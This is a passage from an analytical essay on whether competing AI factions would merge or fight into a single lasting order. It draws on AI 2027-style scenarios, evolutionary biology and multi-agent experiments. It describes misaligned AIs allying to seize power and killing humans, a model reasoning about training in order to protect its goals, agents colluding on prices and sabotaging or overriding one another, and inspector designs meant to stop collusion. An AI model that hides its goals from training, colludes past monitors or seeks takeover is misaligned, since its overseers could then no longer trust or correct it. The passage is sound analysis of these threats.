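Systems with simple goals would find it easier to merge. A paperclip maximiser could describe its goal in a sentence, but a system that tried to respect everything people care about could not. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai points out that *corrigible* systems, which let people correct them or shut them down, could hardly merge with systems that didn't accept human control. If mergers brought great power, corrigible systems might miss out on it.

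Verification is also difficult, because a faction could show its rival one program and run another. If the two sides build a new system together, they don't have to inspect the old ones, but they still need to trust the chips and tools they use to build it. *AI 2027* describes devices that would sit in a sealed box with each chip and report what the chip was doing. Each side would help design the devices and supervise their installation in the other's data centres. The simplest check is to make sure that the chips are turned off, but this would be extremely expensive. *AI 2027* assumes that both sides would hide some data centres anyway, and suggests that this would matter little as long as those were much smaller than the ones under inspection.

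AI systems might also be no better at merging than people are. Companies merge, and noble families used to end feuds by marriage. A program that can hide copies of itself around the world might be a less reliable partner than a person, because it would be harder to punish for breaking a promise. AI systems with very different designs might also understand one another less well than two people do.

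Dai replies that new kinds of minds needn't have our limitations. Development and competition will produce far more designs than evolution did, and those that cooperate well should have an advantage. This is plausible in the long run, but today's AI systems can't merge in his sense, and this ability will probably improve gradually. Factions could have the means to fight a major war long before they could trust a joint successor, as Clifton also warned.

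Even very good verification might not lead to a merger, because the technology that lets two factions trust a successor could also let them trust a contract, and they might then stay separate and trade. Dai's case for merging depends on trade still having other drawbacks, such as haggling and missed opportunities, and these may be small for systems that can exchange millions of messages a second. Peace would end in consolidation only if merging were better than both war and a reliable treaty.

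In the same post, Dai discusses Robin Hanson's hope that robots will keep the peace among themselves with laws that also protect human property. People could then live comfortably on their investments, like retirees in a well-run foreign country. Dai objects that systems that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people couldn't count on such laws to protect them.

### Merger, treaty or alliance

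*AI 2027* has two endings, and an AI named Consensus-1 plays a different role in each. In the first, the leading American and Chinese systems are both misaligned, and in 2029 their governments sign a treaty that replaces both with Consensus-1. Officially, the new AI will want both countries to flourish, but it actually pursues a compromise between the goals of the two systems it replaced, which didn't want to fight each other. This is a full merger, and Consensus-1 has no rival. People enjoy a short period of great wealth, but in 2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly all of them because they are in the way of its expansion.

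In the other ending, the American system, Safer-4, is loyal to its American overseers and the Chinese one is misaligned. The two agree to divide outer space, with most of it going to Safer-4 because its side is stronger. The Chinese system cares little about Earth and would even help to overthrow China's government for a few more per cent of the resources. Here Consensus-1's main purpose is to enforce their treaty, not to replace the parties' goals with a mixture, and it runs on new chips that can run nothing else. Once it occupies a large majority of the chips in both countries, either side would have to win a civil war at home before it could attack the other.

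The second arrangement, a treaty with an enforcer, lies between a merger and an alliance. The parties keep their separate goals, but neither can easily leave. The enforcer is a singleton only if it has both of the powers in Bostrom's definition. A treaty with weaker enforcement doesn't qualify, nor does an alliance. Pablo (2022), in an entry for the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, instead requires that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent. A full merger meets this requirement more clearly than an enforcer that lets each party do as it likes in its own part of space.

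Running the enforcer may also take a lot of resources. Bostrom noted that some singletons would need extra layers of bureaucracy, and that this burden could be greater or smaller than the benefit of better coordination. A merged system could still have this problem if its many copies had to supervise one another.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines a closer race between several companies. The first deal between AI systems comes in October 2027, when two misaligned AIs, the American Agent-4 and the Chinese Deep-1, agree to work together. Agent-4 contributes its research knowledge, and Deep-1 provides access to computing power. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both then work as one organisation. The scenario describes this as a "corporate merger", but it is really an alliance, because each AI keeps its own goal and would seize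 power alone if it could. They cooperate only because neither can win without the other.

They later bargain with Elara-3, an American system that is loyal to people. By then Deep-1 has become Deep-2. Deep-2 and Agent-4 control many weapons but put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. The three agree to give Deep-2 half of space and Agent-4 and Elara-3 a quarter each. Elara-3 also keeps Earth, which the other two don't care much about. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the Chinese government's trust.

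In the scenario, Elara-3 and the United States would probably win a war, but they settle for a quarter of space because they dislike destruction and risk. Nash's bargaining rule also gives less to the more cautious side. Suppose war would leave two equally strong sides with nothing, and one values a share at *x* while the other, more cautious side values it at √*x*. The rule gives the cautious side only a third. Loyalty to people could also be a disadvantage when negotiating with systems that don't mind if people die.

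The three systems design another Consensus-1 to enforce the deal, but making enough chips for it takes about a year. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the computing power used for AI and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, while intelligence agencies try to keep hidden computing power below 5 per cent of the total. Even though this route is peaceful, the economy suffers badly and people face hardship. From the spring, data centres gradually come back online with devices that let auditors check that nobody is using them to train new AI. By the end of 2028 Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, though its designers aren't completely sure that they gave it the right goals. Over the following decades, it does enforce the deal impartially. The two misaligned systems leave for the stars, and humanity settles its quarter of space under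 a world government led by the United States.

These stories describe in detail how a deal might work, but they are weak evidence that one would. The 2026 scenario's main author says he borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* after trying two other endings that ran into problems, so the similar outcomes aren't independent. He also thought the deal could plausibly collapse into a world war and couldn't say whether war or peace was more likely. He chose peace largely because it was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped with the scenario, found its sudden grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he notes that similar things often happen when the group plays out such crises as a game.

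## What biology shows about rivals becoming one organism

Separate living things have merged into one several times in the history of life, so biology has real examples of a process that is hypothetical for AI systems. The cells of animals and plants descend from a union of two microbes, one of which became the mitochondria that supply the cell with energy. Biologists call it a *major evolutionary transition* when units that used to reproduce separately come to reproduce only as parts of something larger. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry developed the idea in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. Their other examples include genes that joined into genomes and single cells that formed bodies.

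West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, set two conditions for a major transition, in which separate individuals become one. The members must be unable to reproduce without one another, and they must have so little conflict that the group acts like a single individual. Many cooperative groups fail at least one condition. Social aphids have little conflict, but their queens can still breed without the soldiers. *Melipona* bees depend on one another, but 5 to 14 per cent of them compete to become queens, which is wasteful for the colony. Slime-mould cells fail both conditions, since they can live alone for many generations and gather into a larger body only when conditions are harsh. West and colleagues think humans fail both too. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, disagrees and lists human societies with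 language as a major transition.

By these standards, the alliance between Agent-4 and Deep-1 in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario isn't one organism, because each could run without the other. A values handshake would meet both conditions, since only the joint successor would remain.

### Relatives and strangers

David Queller's *Liberté, egalité, fraternité* describes two kinds of transition from separate units to a single organism. In a *fraternal* transition, similar, related units stay together, like the cells of a body or the insects in a colony. In an *egalitarian* transition, different, unrelated units join, as the ancestor of mitochondria did with its host. Related units benefit at first from being numerous and specialise later, while unrelated units benefit from the start because each can do something the other can't.

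An AI faction made up of copies of one system resembles a body or a colony, while two rival systems that merge are more like a microbe and its host. Biology offers less guidance on mergers of the second kind. West and colleagues note that biologists understand unions between species much less well than unions within one. Unions between species have happened less often, and mostly longer ago.

"Rivals" may also be the wrong word for the microbes. According to *Evolutionary Connectionism*, unrelated lineages join mainly because their abilities complement each other. Two AI factions fighting over the same chips have less to offer each other. The comparison fits better if one faction has the best research and the other has most of the hardware, but the second could copy the research and might then no longer need the first.

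### Hamilton's rule for copies and rivals

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping another individual at a cost to oneself. Let *C* be the number of offspring the helper gives up and *B* the number of extra offspring the other individual has. Their relatedness, *r*, is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings and 0 for strangers. Helping spreads if

*rB* > *C*.

Suppose an individual who helps another has 2 fewer offspring, and the other has 3 more. Between clones, *rB* is 3, which is more than the 2 offspring lost, so helping spreads. Between full siblings it is 1.5, so helping doesn't spread. Between strangers it is 0, however large the benefit.

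Insect workers are not clones, but they can still benefit in evolutionary terms by helping their mother, rather than their sisters, to breed. In a species with ordinary inheritance, a worker whose parents mate only with each other is as closely related to her siblings as she would be to her own young, so three extra siblings outweigh two lost offspring. If her mother mated with many males, most of the extra young would be half-siblings, with an *r* of 1/4. Three half-siblings would count for 0.75 and two offspring of her own for 1, so she would do better to breed.

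West and colleagues found that complex bodies and the most integrated insect societies began only where helpers were as closely related to the young they raised as to their own offspring. They argue that a bigger benefit from helping can't make up for lower relatedness. It could make helping worthwhile, but conflicts of interest would remain, so the group still wouldn't act as one individual.

For AI systems, the nearest thing to *r* is how much one system values what the other achieves. If two copies both want the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible, *r* is 1, and either would give up two data centres so that the other could gain three. But if each copy wants to keep *itself* running, *r* is 0, even though their code is identical. It is also 0 between a system that wants paperclips and one that wants staples, so neither would make a sacrifice purely for the other's sake.

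Unrelated partners can still cooperate if the benefit comes back to the helper. Suppose a microbe inside an insect gives up 2 offspring to provide a benefit worth 3. If its descendants spread freely to other insects, much of that benefit may go to unrelated microbes. But if they can travel only in the host's eggs, whatever helps the host also helps them, and the microbe gains 3 after giving up 2. This works best if all the microbes in one host are clones. If ten unrelated strains share the host equally, a strain that gives up all 2 offspring itself gets only a tenth of the benefit, or 0.3.

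A joint successor would give two AI rivals a shared interest in much the same way. Anything that strengthens the successor serves both goals in the agreed proportion, so neither rival has to care about the other's goal.

### What keeps the parts together

Most animals begin life as a single cell. This bottleneck makes all the cells in a body clones, apart from new mutations, and limits the advantage a selfish mutation can gain. In Queller's example, a mutant cell that pushes its way into the reproductive tissue at the expense of the rest of the body has an advantage only in the body where it first appears. Each of its descendants founds a body in which every cell carries the mutation, so there are no normal cells to exploit and the whole body suffers. Mutants that divide faster are more dangerous because they gain with every division. An AI faction could build a similar bottleneck by starting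 each new site from one carefully checked copy.

Partners of different species can't rely on kinship, and Szathmáry says they rely mainly on fairness in reproduction instead. Before genes were joined into chromosomes, for example, one gene could copy itself faster than the others and crowd them out. Once they were joined, the cell copied them all together. Mitochondria and the *Buchnera* bacteria in aphids likewise pass from parent to offspring with their hosts. West and colleagues report that when parasitic bacteria evolved into helpful partners, they tended to lose the ability to spread from one host to another. These are perhaps the closest natural parallels to enemies becoming allies, and they suggest that an AI merger would be safer if neither side could still copy itself outside the joint system.

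Division of labour makes separation harder. Suppose two individuals each have one unit of effort to spend on two tasks, and effort *x* produces *x*² units of work. If both split their effort equally, together they produce half a unit of each task. If each specialises in a different task, they produce a whole unit of each. But if effort *x* produces √*x*, they do better as generalists, with about 1.4 units of each task instead of 1. Specialising therefore increases output only when concentrating on a task makes the work more efficient. Over many generations, specialisation can increase until neither side can do without the other. Queens of the higher termites can't reproduce without workers, and a mitochondrion can't reproduce outside its cell.

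AI systems could undo this kind of dependence more easily, since a specialised copy could load a general-purpose program from a backup. They may also face a tradeoff that cells don't. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that intelligent parts may be more useful to a group, but simpler parts are easier to control. To keep its parts obedient, a merged system might have to make them less capable.

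Animals and plants also enforce cooperation. Honeybee workers destroy eggs laid by other workers, which leaves little reason to lay any. In one *Melipona* species, Queller reports, nearly 16 per cent of females become queens and workers behead almost all of them within a day. Between species, squid expel luminous bacteria that fail to glow, and legumes feed cooperative root bacteria better than uncooperative ones. West and colleagues nevertheless think such policing has played a limited part in major transitions. The first rounds of policing bring the largest benefit, so selection tends to stop at an intermediate level of policing, which leaves some cheating. This is a discouraging precedent for holding AI rivals together with an enforcer such as Consensus-1, although its designers could aim for stricter enforcement than evolution normally produces.

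### Larger minds

In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge compared the future of AI to the origin of multicellular life. He asked why ancient Egypt didn't come to rule the world if each conquest makes the next one easier, and answered that coordination was difficult. A pharaoh has to send a general, who may try to seize the throne, and officials, who may keep the taxes. An AI system could send an exact copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it.

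Millidge thinks that if this removed the main limit on size, minds could become much larger, just as living things did when cells formed bodies. At some point other minds might do better by joining such a "super-mind" than by staying outside, and everything could converge on a singleton. He thinks nobody would get out of a singleton once it formed, so the probability of ending up in one should rise over time.

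The argument is weakest when it moves from copies to former rivals. Sending a copy solves the pharaoh's problem because the copy wants what the original wants. A former rival has different goals, and faster communication doesn't change them. Millidge replies that a super-mind would have to offer values its members could share, because a mind that doesn't care about paperclips won't join one that does. He compares this to liberalism, which allowed people with different beliefs to build large and successful societies. But this assumes that minds are free to refuse, and a faction that is losing a war might join on much worse terms. One commenter on the published talk also doubted that the trust and affection machines developed for one another would extend to people.

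Millidge called this part of his talk speculative and described ways it could turn out differently. Minds might come together for a particular purpose and then separate, as slime moulds do. Some parts of a super-mind might start multiplying at the expense of the rest, which he calls mind cancer. Distance would also limit a super-mind's size. Signals would take minutes to cross a mind built around a star and years to reach Alpha Centauri, so a colony there would have to think for itself. The parent mind would then face an alignment problem, and might not send a colony if it expected the colony's goals to drift.

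### Other proposed transitions

Szathmáry has also applied his theory to AI. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide which AI systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection happens in an open environment. The danger is that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction favours the systems best at escaping it, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. The researchers warn of a new major transition in which evolving AI replaces or dominates humans.

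The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI systems would be dangerous but thinks its closeness has been overstated. *Reply to Boudry* (2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and argues that the stakes justify acting early. It also concedes that this copying isn't yet a result of evolution. Even if the paper is right about the danger, an ecosystem of selfish AI systems would provide the rivals that the war argument starts with, but no reason for them to unite.

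Other biologists have considered unions between AI and people. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) imagines a society where everyone carries an AI device and children receive a copy of their parents' algorithms. Selection could then act on the human and the device as a pair, until neither did well without the other. *Cognition spaces* (2026) looks instead at memes, ideas that spread from mind to mind, which language models can now copy and recombine.

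In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey also considers a case more relevant to a singleton, in which a powerful central AI regulates human affairs for a very long time, improving through retraining but never reproducing. He argues that such an AI would change how humans evolve without creating a new evolutionary individual, because there would be no population of such systems for selection to act on.

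### One organism or many

The most serious problem with the analogy is that a singleton formed by war or merger would have no rivals, whereas the new organisms competed with one another after every known transition. Cells, for example, joined into bodies that fought, ate and outbred each other. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight major transitions in nearly 4 billion years, and none left a single organism in charge. The winners also didn't eliminate everything that stayed separate. Szathmáry notes that one can still regard the Earth as a habitat dominated by prokaryotes, the simple cells that include bacteria.

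Millidge points to plankton, which compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean without one kind wiping out the rest. An organism has limited energy, so it can't be the best at everything. Each new species also creates opportunities for others. And the more common a species becomes, the more its enemies gain by specialising against it, which Millidge likens to a coalition forming against someone about to take over. An AI faction might escape some of these limits by copying whatever its rivals did well. Still, biology better supports the idea that some factions will merge than the idea that all of them will.

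Competition between groups also helps to make each group behave as one. Rainey describes an experiment with red and green bacteria in which the green ones grew faster. Researchers put equal mixtures into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they picked 30 wells and used each to start two new communities. When they picked the wells at random, green had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they picked those closest to an even mixture, the mixtures survived. Selection between communities had countered the advantage of the faster-growing cells. A singleton would have no competitors to put it under similar pressure, so its unity would have to come from its design.

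Partnerships without a merger are also common. Legumes can grow without their root bacteria, and squid and their luminous bacteria remain separate organisms even though the squid strictly polices the bacteria. Even very close unions sometimes end. Some parasites of humans have lost their mitochondria, and several lineages have lost their plastids, the structures that carry out photosynthesis in plants.

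Evolution has no foresight, which may explain why full mergers are so rare. A trait that prevents conflict spreads only if it brings an immediate benefit. Leaf-cutter ants, for example, remove foreign fungus from their gardens because mixing strains reduces the harvest. Removing it also aligns the interests of the ants and their own fungus over the long run, but selection could not have favoured it for that reason. AI systems could plan a merger and carry it out all at once, without waiting for each step to bring a benefit.

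Foresight could also prevent a merger. The ancestor of mitochondria couldn't have known that its descendants would lose their independence, but an AI faction could predict that a partnership would make it dependent and keep enough hardware and skills to survive outside it.

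## Whether the winner would stay united

A victorious AI faction would probably consist of millions of copies of one system, running on machines all over the world. Some copies would do specialised work, such as designing chips or guarding mines, and newer versions would eventually replace them all. Premise 3, that the war leaves a lasting order, could fail if these copies or versions developed different goals.

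Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton's copies can disagree about a great deal, as long as a higher authority can make them obey. In a *secession*, some copies, such as those that run the mines, stop obeying and keep their machines, and the centre can't force them back. In a *renewed war*, parts of the old victor fight each other for control of the whole. Only these two outcomes would refute the convergence claim; a rebellion that the centre easily puts down would not.

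### Copies that look after themselves

Identical copies would be rivals if each wanted computing power for itself, but a system could change that goal before copying itself. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) explains why it would want to. The paper is about software copies of human brains, but the reasoning applies to any mind that can be copied. Suppose A is about to create B and C and cares equally about both. If B later seized ten of C's servers and broke four of them, B would gain six and C would lose ten, which A would count as a loss of four. A therefore does better if it makes B and C also care equally about both. A system that copied itself in a hurry during a war might not take this precaution.

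Copies of the same model can sabotage one another when their aims are incompatible, as an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows. Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about one another. It ran 120 episodes with each model it tested. Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one copy locking the others out or never ended. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, though in some of these one copy had first won by force and then backed down. In several episodes the Mythos 5 copies held a contest between their programs, and the losers accepted the result.

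These copies fought because Anthropic had given them conflicting instructions, which a careful victor would avoid giving its own copies. The experiment still shows that copies with identical code can fight. It also shows that they can end a conflict without splitting up permanently, but they often did so by asking a human to intervene, and a victor's copies would need some other authority to appeal to.

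### Learning apart

Copies that start with the same goal could drift apart as they learn from different experiences. Suppose each copy's priorities shift by one point a day in a random direction. After a year, its priorities will typically have moved about 19 points, the square root of 365, and two copies will typically be about 27 points apart.

Shulman's remedy is to replace the copies before they have time to drift far. The system saves a version of itself, tests it thoroughly in staged situations and makes as many copies as it needs. After each copy has worked for a short period, the system deletes it and starts a fresh one from the saved version. Shulman thought billions of such copies could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force that all shared the same values. He called such a group a *superorganism* because its members would accept deletion for the sake of their shared aims.

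Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that short-lived copies would be bad at innovation. If copies adapt to different tasks, there may be no easy way to combine what they have learnt in a single mind, and a copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Shulman's scheme allows the system to save a new version after a copy has learnt something useful. But the new version would also contain any change in values that the learning caused, and Hanson doubts that the values of a large mind can easily be separated from the rest of it. Finding and removing such changes could take a lot of work.

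Hanson also points out that animals and human organisations share values most strongly on a small scale. A single brain is more united than a family, and a firm more united than a nation. This is weaker evidence about AI systems because they can be copied exactly, unlike a firm's most loyal employee. His doubt about separating values from skills is harder to answer, because nobody can yet read a neural network's goals from its code.

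Hanson thinks the victor's copies may not need shared values to stay united. Property rights, contracts and trade already let people with different aims work together, and copies could agree to the terms of their existence before they were created. A victor that governed its copies in this way would still be a singleton if its courts and police had the final say.

Hanson adds that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents with identical prompts had to choose between two services without seeing one another's choices. After learning that one service had worked, they could all choose it and leave the other idle. Anthropic found something similar when agents had to share a system with limited capacity. In one run, they submitted 2.4 million job requests, and the system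 accepted only 117.

Copies that think alike could waste a great deal, but they would be less likely to split. If every copy abandoned the old goal at the same moment, none would be left to defend it, so the singleton would stay united despite the change.

### Subagents with narrow jobs

A victor also has to divide up its work, and a subagent may prioritise its own task over the goals of the whole system. For example, a subagent trained only to maximise a chip factory's output may hoard electricity that other factories need.

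Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether agents that behave well alone also behave well together. They gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. The job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so even a program that treated only 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in a group of 100, and nobody without sepsis, would cost $1,445 per patient.

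The teams usually sacrificed more safety than the single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and no more than about 5 for the other two models. The second job was to build a news recommender that balanced popularity against misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. So more capable models were not reliably better or worse at working in teams.

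Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a shared problem to the others. The coders tended to stay within their own parts of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it was missing sick patients or try to fix it. These three differences accounted for 84 per cent of the single agents' advantage in the sepsis task, though the link was weaker for the news recommender. Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. Putting one coder in charge of the whole system's safety and giving everyone a written safety specification helped most.

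These agents all had the same assignment within one organisation, and they failed through neglect. None of them tried to break away. Neglect could still give a rebellion time to grow, because a copy that noticed a suspicious shipment of drones might assume another copy was dealing with it. A victor could appoint a security chief to prevent this, but the chief would then be well placed to seize power.

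*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents with a single coordinator that acted for everyone, across 77 scenarios in four settings. The agents served different people who wanted different things. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent that ran jobs on a shared computing budget, which was too small for all of them. Teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result when the agents could message each other, and 7 per cent when they couldn't. The coordinator achieved 64 per cent.

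Larger teams did worse, partly because many agents never did anything. When teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that took any action fell from 82 to 25 per cent. The GPT and Qwen models also stopped or cut back other agents' jobs without permission an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. This was unfair to the users whose jobs were affected, but the group usually scored higher when it happened.

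Paliskara and colleagues found that some simple changes helped a lot. Adding a leader to the Claude teams improved their results at every team size. In another setting, where agents booked urgent appointments at a full clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent.

Each agent worked for a different person, so these teams resemble a coalition of factions more than copies within a single faction. A coalition whose members keep separate goals could expect more trouble of this kind than a victor with a single goal.

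Today's agents may also be unusually bad at cooperating. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) says that many multi-agent systems rely mainly on elaborate prompts, and predicts that developers will start training agents to cooperate. A victor would have another advantage over the teams in these experiments, because a faction whose subagents ignored or sabotaged each other would probably have lost the war. But winning is evidence of unity against an enemy, and that unity may not last once the enemy is gone.

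### Raising a loyal successor

If the winner wants to improve itself, it has to train new versions and give them power. It then faces the problem its own developers failed to solve. A successor might learn the wrong goal or hide the goal it has.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes an early form of the reasoning that such hiding requires. In transcripts from standard tests, the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, without any prompting, how its actions might affect future versions of itself. For example, it reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the behaviour and make it more common later. Højmark and Newman call this *update-aware reasoning*. Their best guess is that it developed from the model's habit of working out how to earn rewards during training.

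In the examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that it was protecting goals its developers wanted. A system with other goals could use the same reasoning to behave well throughout training and then pursue its own aims. The transcripts show that a model can think about its training in this way, but they don't show that it can control the result.

Update-aware reasoning could help or hurt a victor. A ruling system that protected its goals during retraining would drift less, but a successor that did the same could pass every loyalty test and betray the victor once in charge.

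A disloyal successor would not necessarily end the singleton. If it replaced every old copy at once, the world would still have a single ruler. A gradual replacement would be more dangerous, because the old version might discover the betrayal when each controlled half the machines. The victor could reduce this risk by learning more about how training works. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The victor could also stop training successors because, unlike a faction at war, it would have no rival to overtake it.

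### The case for a permanent order

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the strongest claims for permanence in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). *Lock-in* here means that a feature of the world, such as its ruler's goals, becomes fixed for a very long time. They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals perfectly and to build institutions that would pursue them for millions or even trillions of years.

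The argument starts from computers' ability to copy information exactly and repair damage to it. Suppose a victor stores three copies of every bit of its original code, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted before the next check. If the victor restores each bit to the value most copies have, it will get about three bits in a million wrong. With five copies, it will get about one in 100 million wrong. The victor can also restart its original self and ask whether it approves of how things have changed.

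A human dictator has neither option. Dictators age and die, and their heirs may want something else. An AI ruler could run for as long as it had working hardware, so it would never need an heir, though it could choose to train one.

Storing the original system exactly protects its goal, but doesn't force later copies to follow it. The copies in power would still have to keep consulting the original and obey its answer. An original that has been inactive for a thousand years may also misunderstand the situation it has to judge, or depend on a dishonest summary of it. If the original had a hidden flaw, the victor would preserve that too.

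Copies could guard against dishonesty by watching each other. Shulman described a way for two superorganisms that don't trust each other to enforce a treaty, and a single victor could adapt it. Inspectors from both sides would work together inside a program that protected them from tampering, and each could independently warn the outside world of a violation. Their messages would be short and public, to make secret codes difficult, and the system would regularly reset the inspectors to a saved state so that they couldn't carry secrets home. Shulman thought that many superorganisms could join in this way to form a singleton.

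The inspectors would have to avoid colluding. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents acted as competing sellers. When they had a private channel, they began to fix prices almost immediately, and they still matched prices to the penny when Anthropic removed all direct communication. Inspectors made from the same saved version as the copies they were checking would also tend to share their blind spots.

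To last permanently, the singleton would need an extremely low risk of breaking up. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that part of it broke away successfully, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of staying whole for 1,000 years. For the same chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be one in a million. *AGI and Lock-In* is about what would be feasible, and a hurried victor might not take all the precautions needed. Still, even an order that lasted only 1,000 years would span about forty human generations.

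### Would a singleton decay?

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson gives a reason to expect the yearly risk to grow, which is that many complex systems become less flexible with age. As programmers add features to a large software system haphazardly, parts that used to be separate come to depend on each other, and each change makes the next one harder. Reorganising the code helps for a while, but people almost always end up rewriting the system from scratch. Legal systems also grow more tangled, and older firms tend to grow more slowly. Hanson thinks the rise and fall of empires suggests that they rot too, and cites a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues which found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged.

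By contrast, industries with many competing firms and whole biospheres keep innovating. Hanson asks whether a world government would be more like these or more like an ageing firm. He also lists older concerns that, without outside competitors, its politics could turn towards internal conflicts and the pursuit of privileges, and that the diversity of its population could lead to armed rebellion.

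Hanson was writing about human institutions and leaves his question open. Some of his examples apply directly to an AI singleton, which would be a large software system running on changing hardware. It could return to a saved version if its code became too tangled, but the old version might not be able to run the factories built since. Writing a replacement from scratch would bring back the danger of a disloyal successor.

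A singleton could also decay without dividing. An old firm usually disappears because a better one takes its customers, but a singleton has no such competitor, so it could become slow and wasteful without losing control of anything. Decay would threaten premise 3 only if it weakened the centre more than the parts that might break away, for instance if security copies stopped noticing stolen hardware while a remote mining operation stayed efficient.

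### Breaking away and fighting again

A new war is most likely within a coalition that has lost its common enemy. Suppose A and B are equally strong allies with a 60 per cent chance of beating a third faction and equally sharing a prize worth 1. The alliance is worth 0.3 to each. If they fought each other first, each would have a 50 per cent chance of surviving, and the survivor would have a 20 per cent chance against the third faction, so fighting would be worth 0.1 to each. Once the third faction is defeated, each ally has half the prize. If a war between them would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, fighting is now worth 0.4, which is 0.1 less than peace. Before the victory, fighting was worth 0.2 less than keeping the alliance.

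Peace is still slightly better, at 0.5, but it has become fragile. B might attack first if it expected A to grow stronger, as in Fearon's account of preventive war. The United States and the Soviet Union became rivals soon after defeating Germany together, though they never fought each other directly.

The collapse of such a coalition would count against premise 2 more than premise 3, because an alliance whose members can leave, like the one between Agent-4 and Deep-1, was never a singleton.

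A rebellion inside a true singleton would start from a much weaker position. Under the squared formula used earlier for battles over hardware, rebels with 10 per cent of the machines would have about a 1 per cent chance of winning the first exchange, while rebels with 40 per cent would have about a 31 per cent chance. A few disloyal copies are therefore much less dangerous than an even split, which might follow a half-finished version change or a dispute between two large departments.

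If the winner did split in two, loyalty within each half could make the war worse. Shulman imagines a power that can destroy its enemy with a surprise attack but would lose 90 per cent of its own members to retaliation. This would be a disaster for individuals who care about their own survival, but a superorganism could regard it as routine, since it constantly deletes and replaces its members and could build new hardware from the resources it captured.

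Distance gives rebels their best chance of leaving without a fight. Even within the solar system, a message from Earth to Mars can take 22 minutes, which would feel like about 15 days to a system that thought 1,000 times faster than a person. News of a rebellion at Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to the sun, would take more than four years to reach Earth. A fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need another 44 years to get there. If the rebels had enough raw material to double their industry every two years, it would have grown to about 16 million times its original size by the time the fleet arrived.

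The victor could send inspectors with every colony, newly copied from the same saved version, and give them control of the colony's weapons. Each colony would still add to the risk of a breakaway. If 1,000 colonies each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of breaking away, the chance that at least one succeeded in a given year would be about 1 in 1,000. Shulman thought that minds wanting a singleton would have to create it before they spread through space, because it might be impossible afterwards. For a similar reason, a victor that already ruled the solar system might send out no colonies, as Millidge suggested, or ensure that anything it sent to the stars could never grow strong enough to come back and fight.

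## Conditions under which no single order forms

Under some conditions no singleton would form, whereas a colony that breaks away divides one that already exists. The convergence claim is false if war or peaceful bargaining leaves two or more factions that can't overrule each other, or no faction at all. If two rivals coexisted for a thousand years before one won, the claim would still strictly hold because it has no deadline, but the delay would matter to everyone who lived in the meantime.

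### How much a lead in fighting is worth

Economists call a rivalry with no ruler *anarchy*. Hirshleifer (1995) argued in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* that anarchy is fragile but isn't chaos. His book chapter of the same title gives examples including gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners fighting claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals competing for females. In his model, each contestant divides its effort between producing things with the resources it holds and fighting to keep them or gain more. The rivalry lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and every contestant has enough income to survive.

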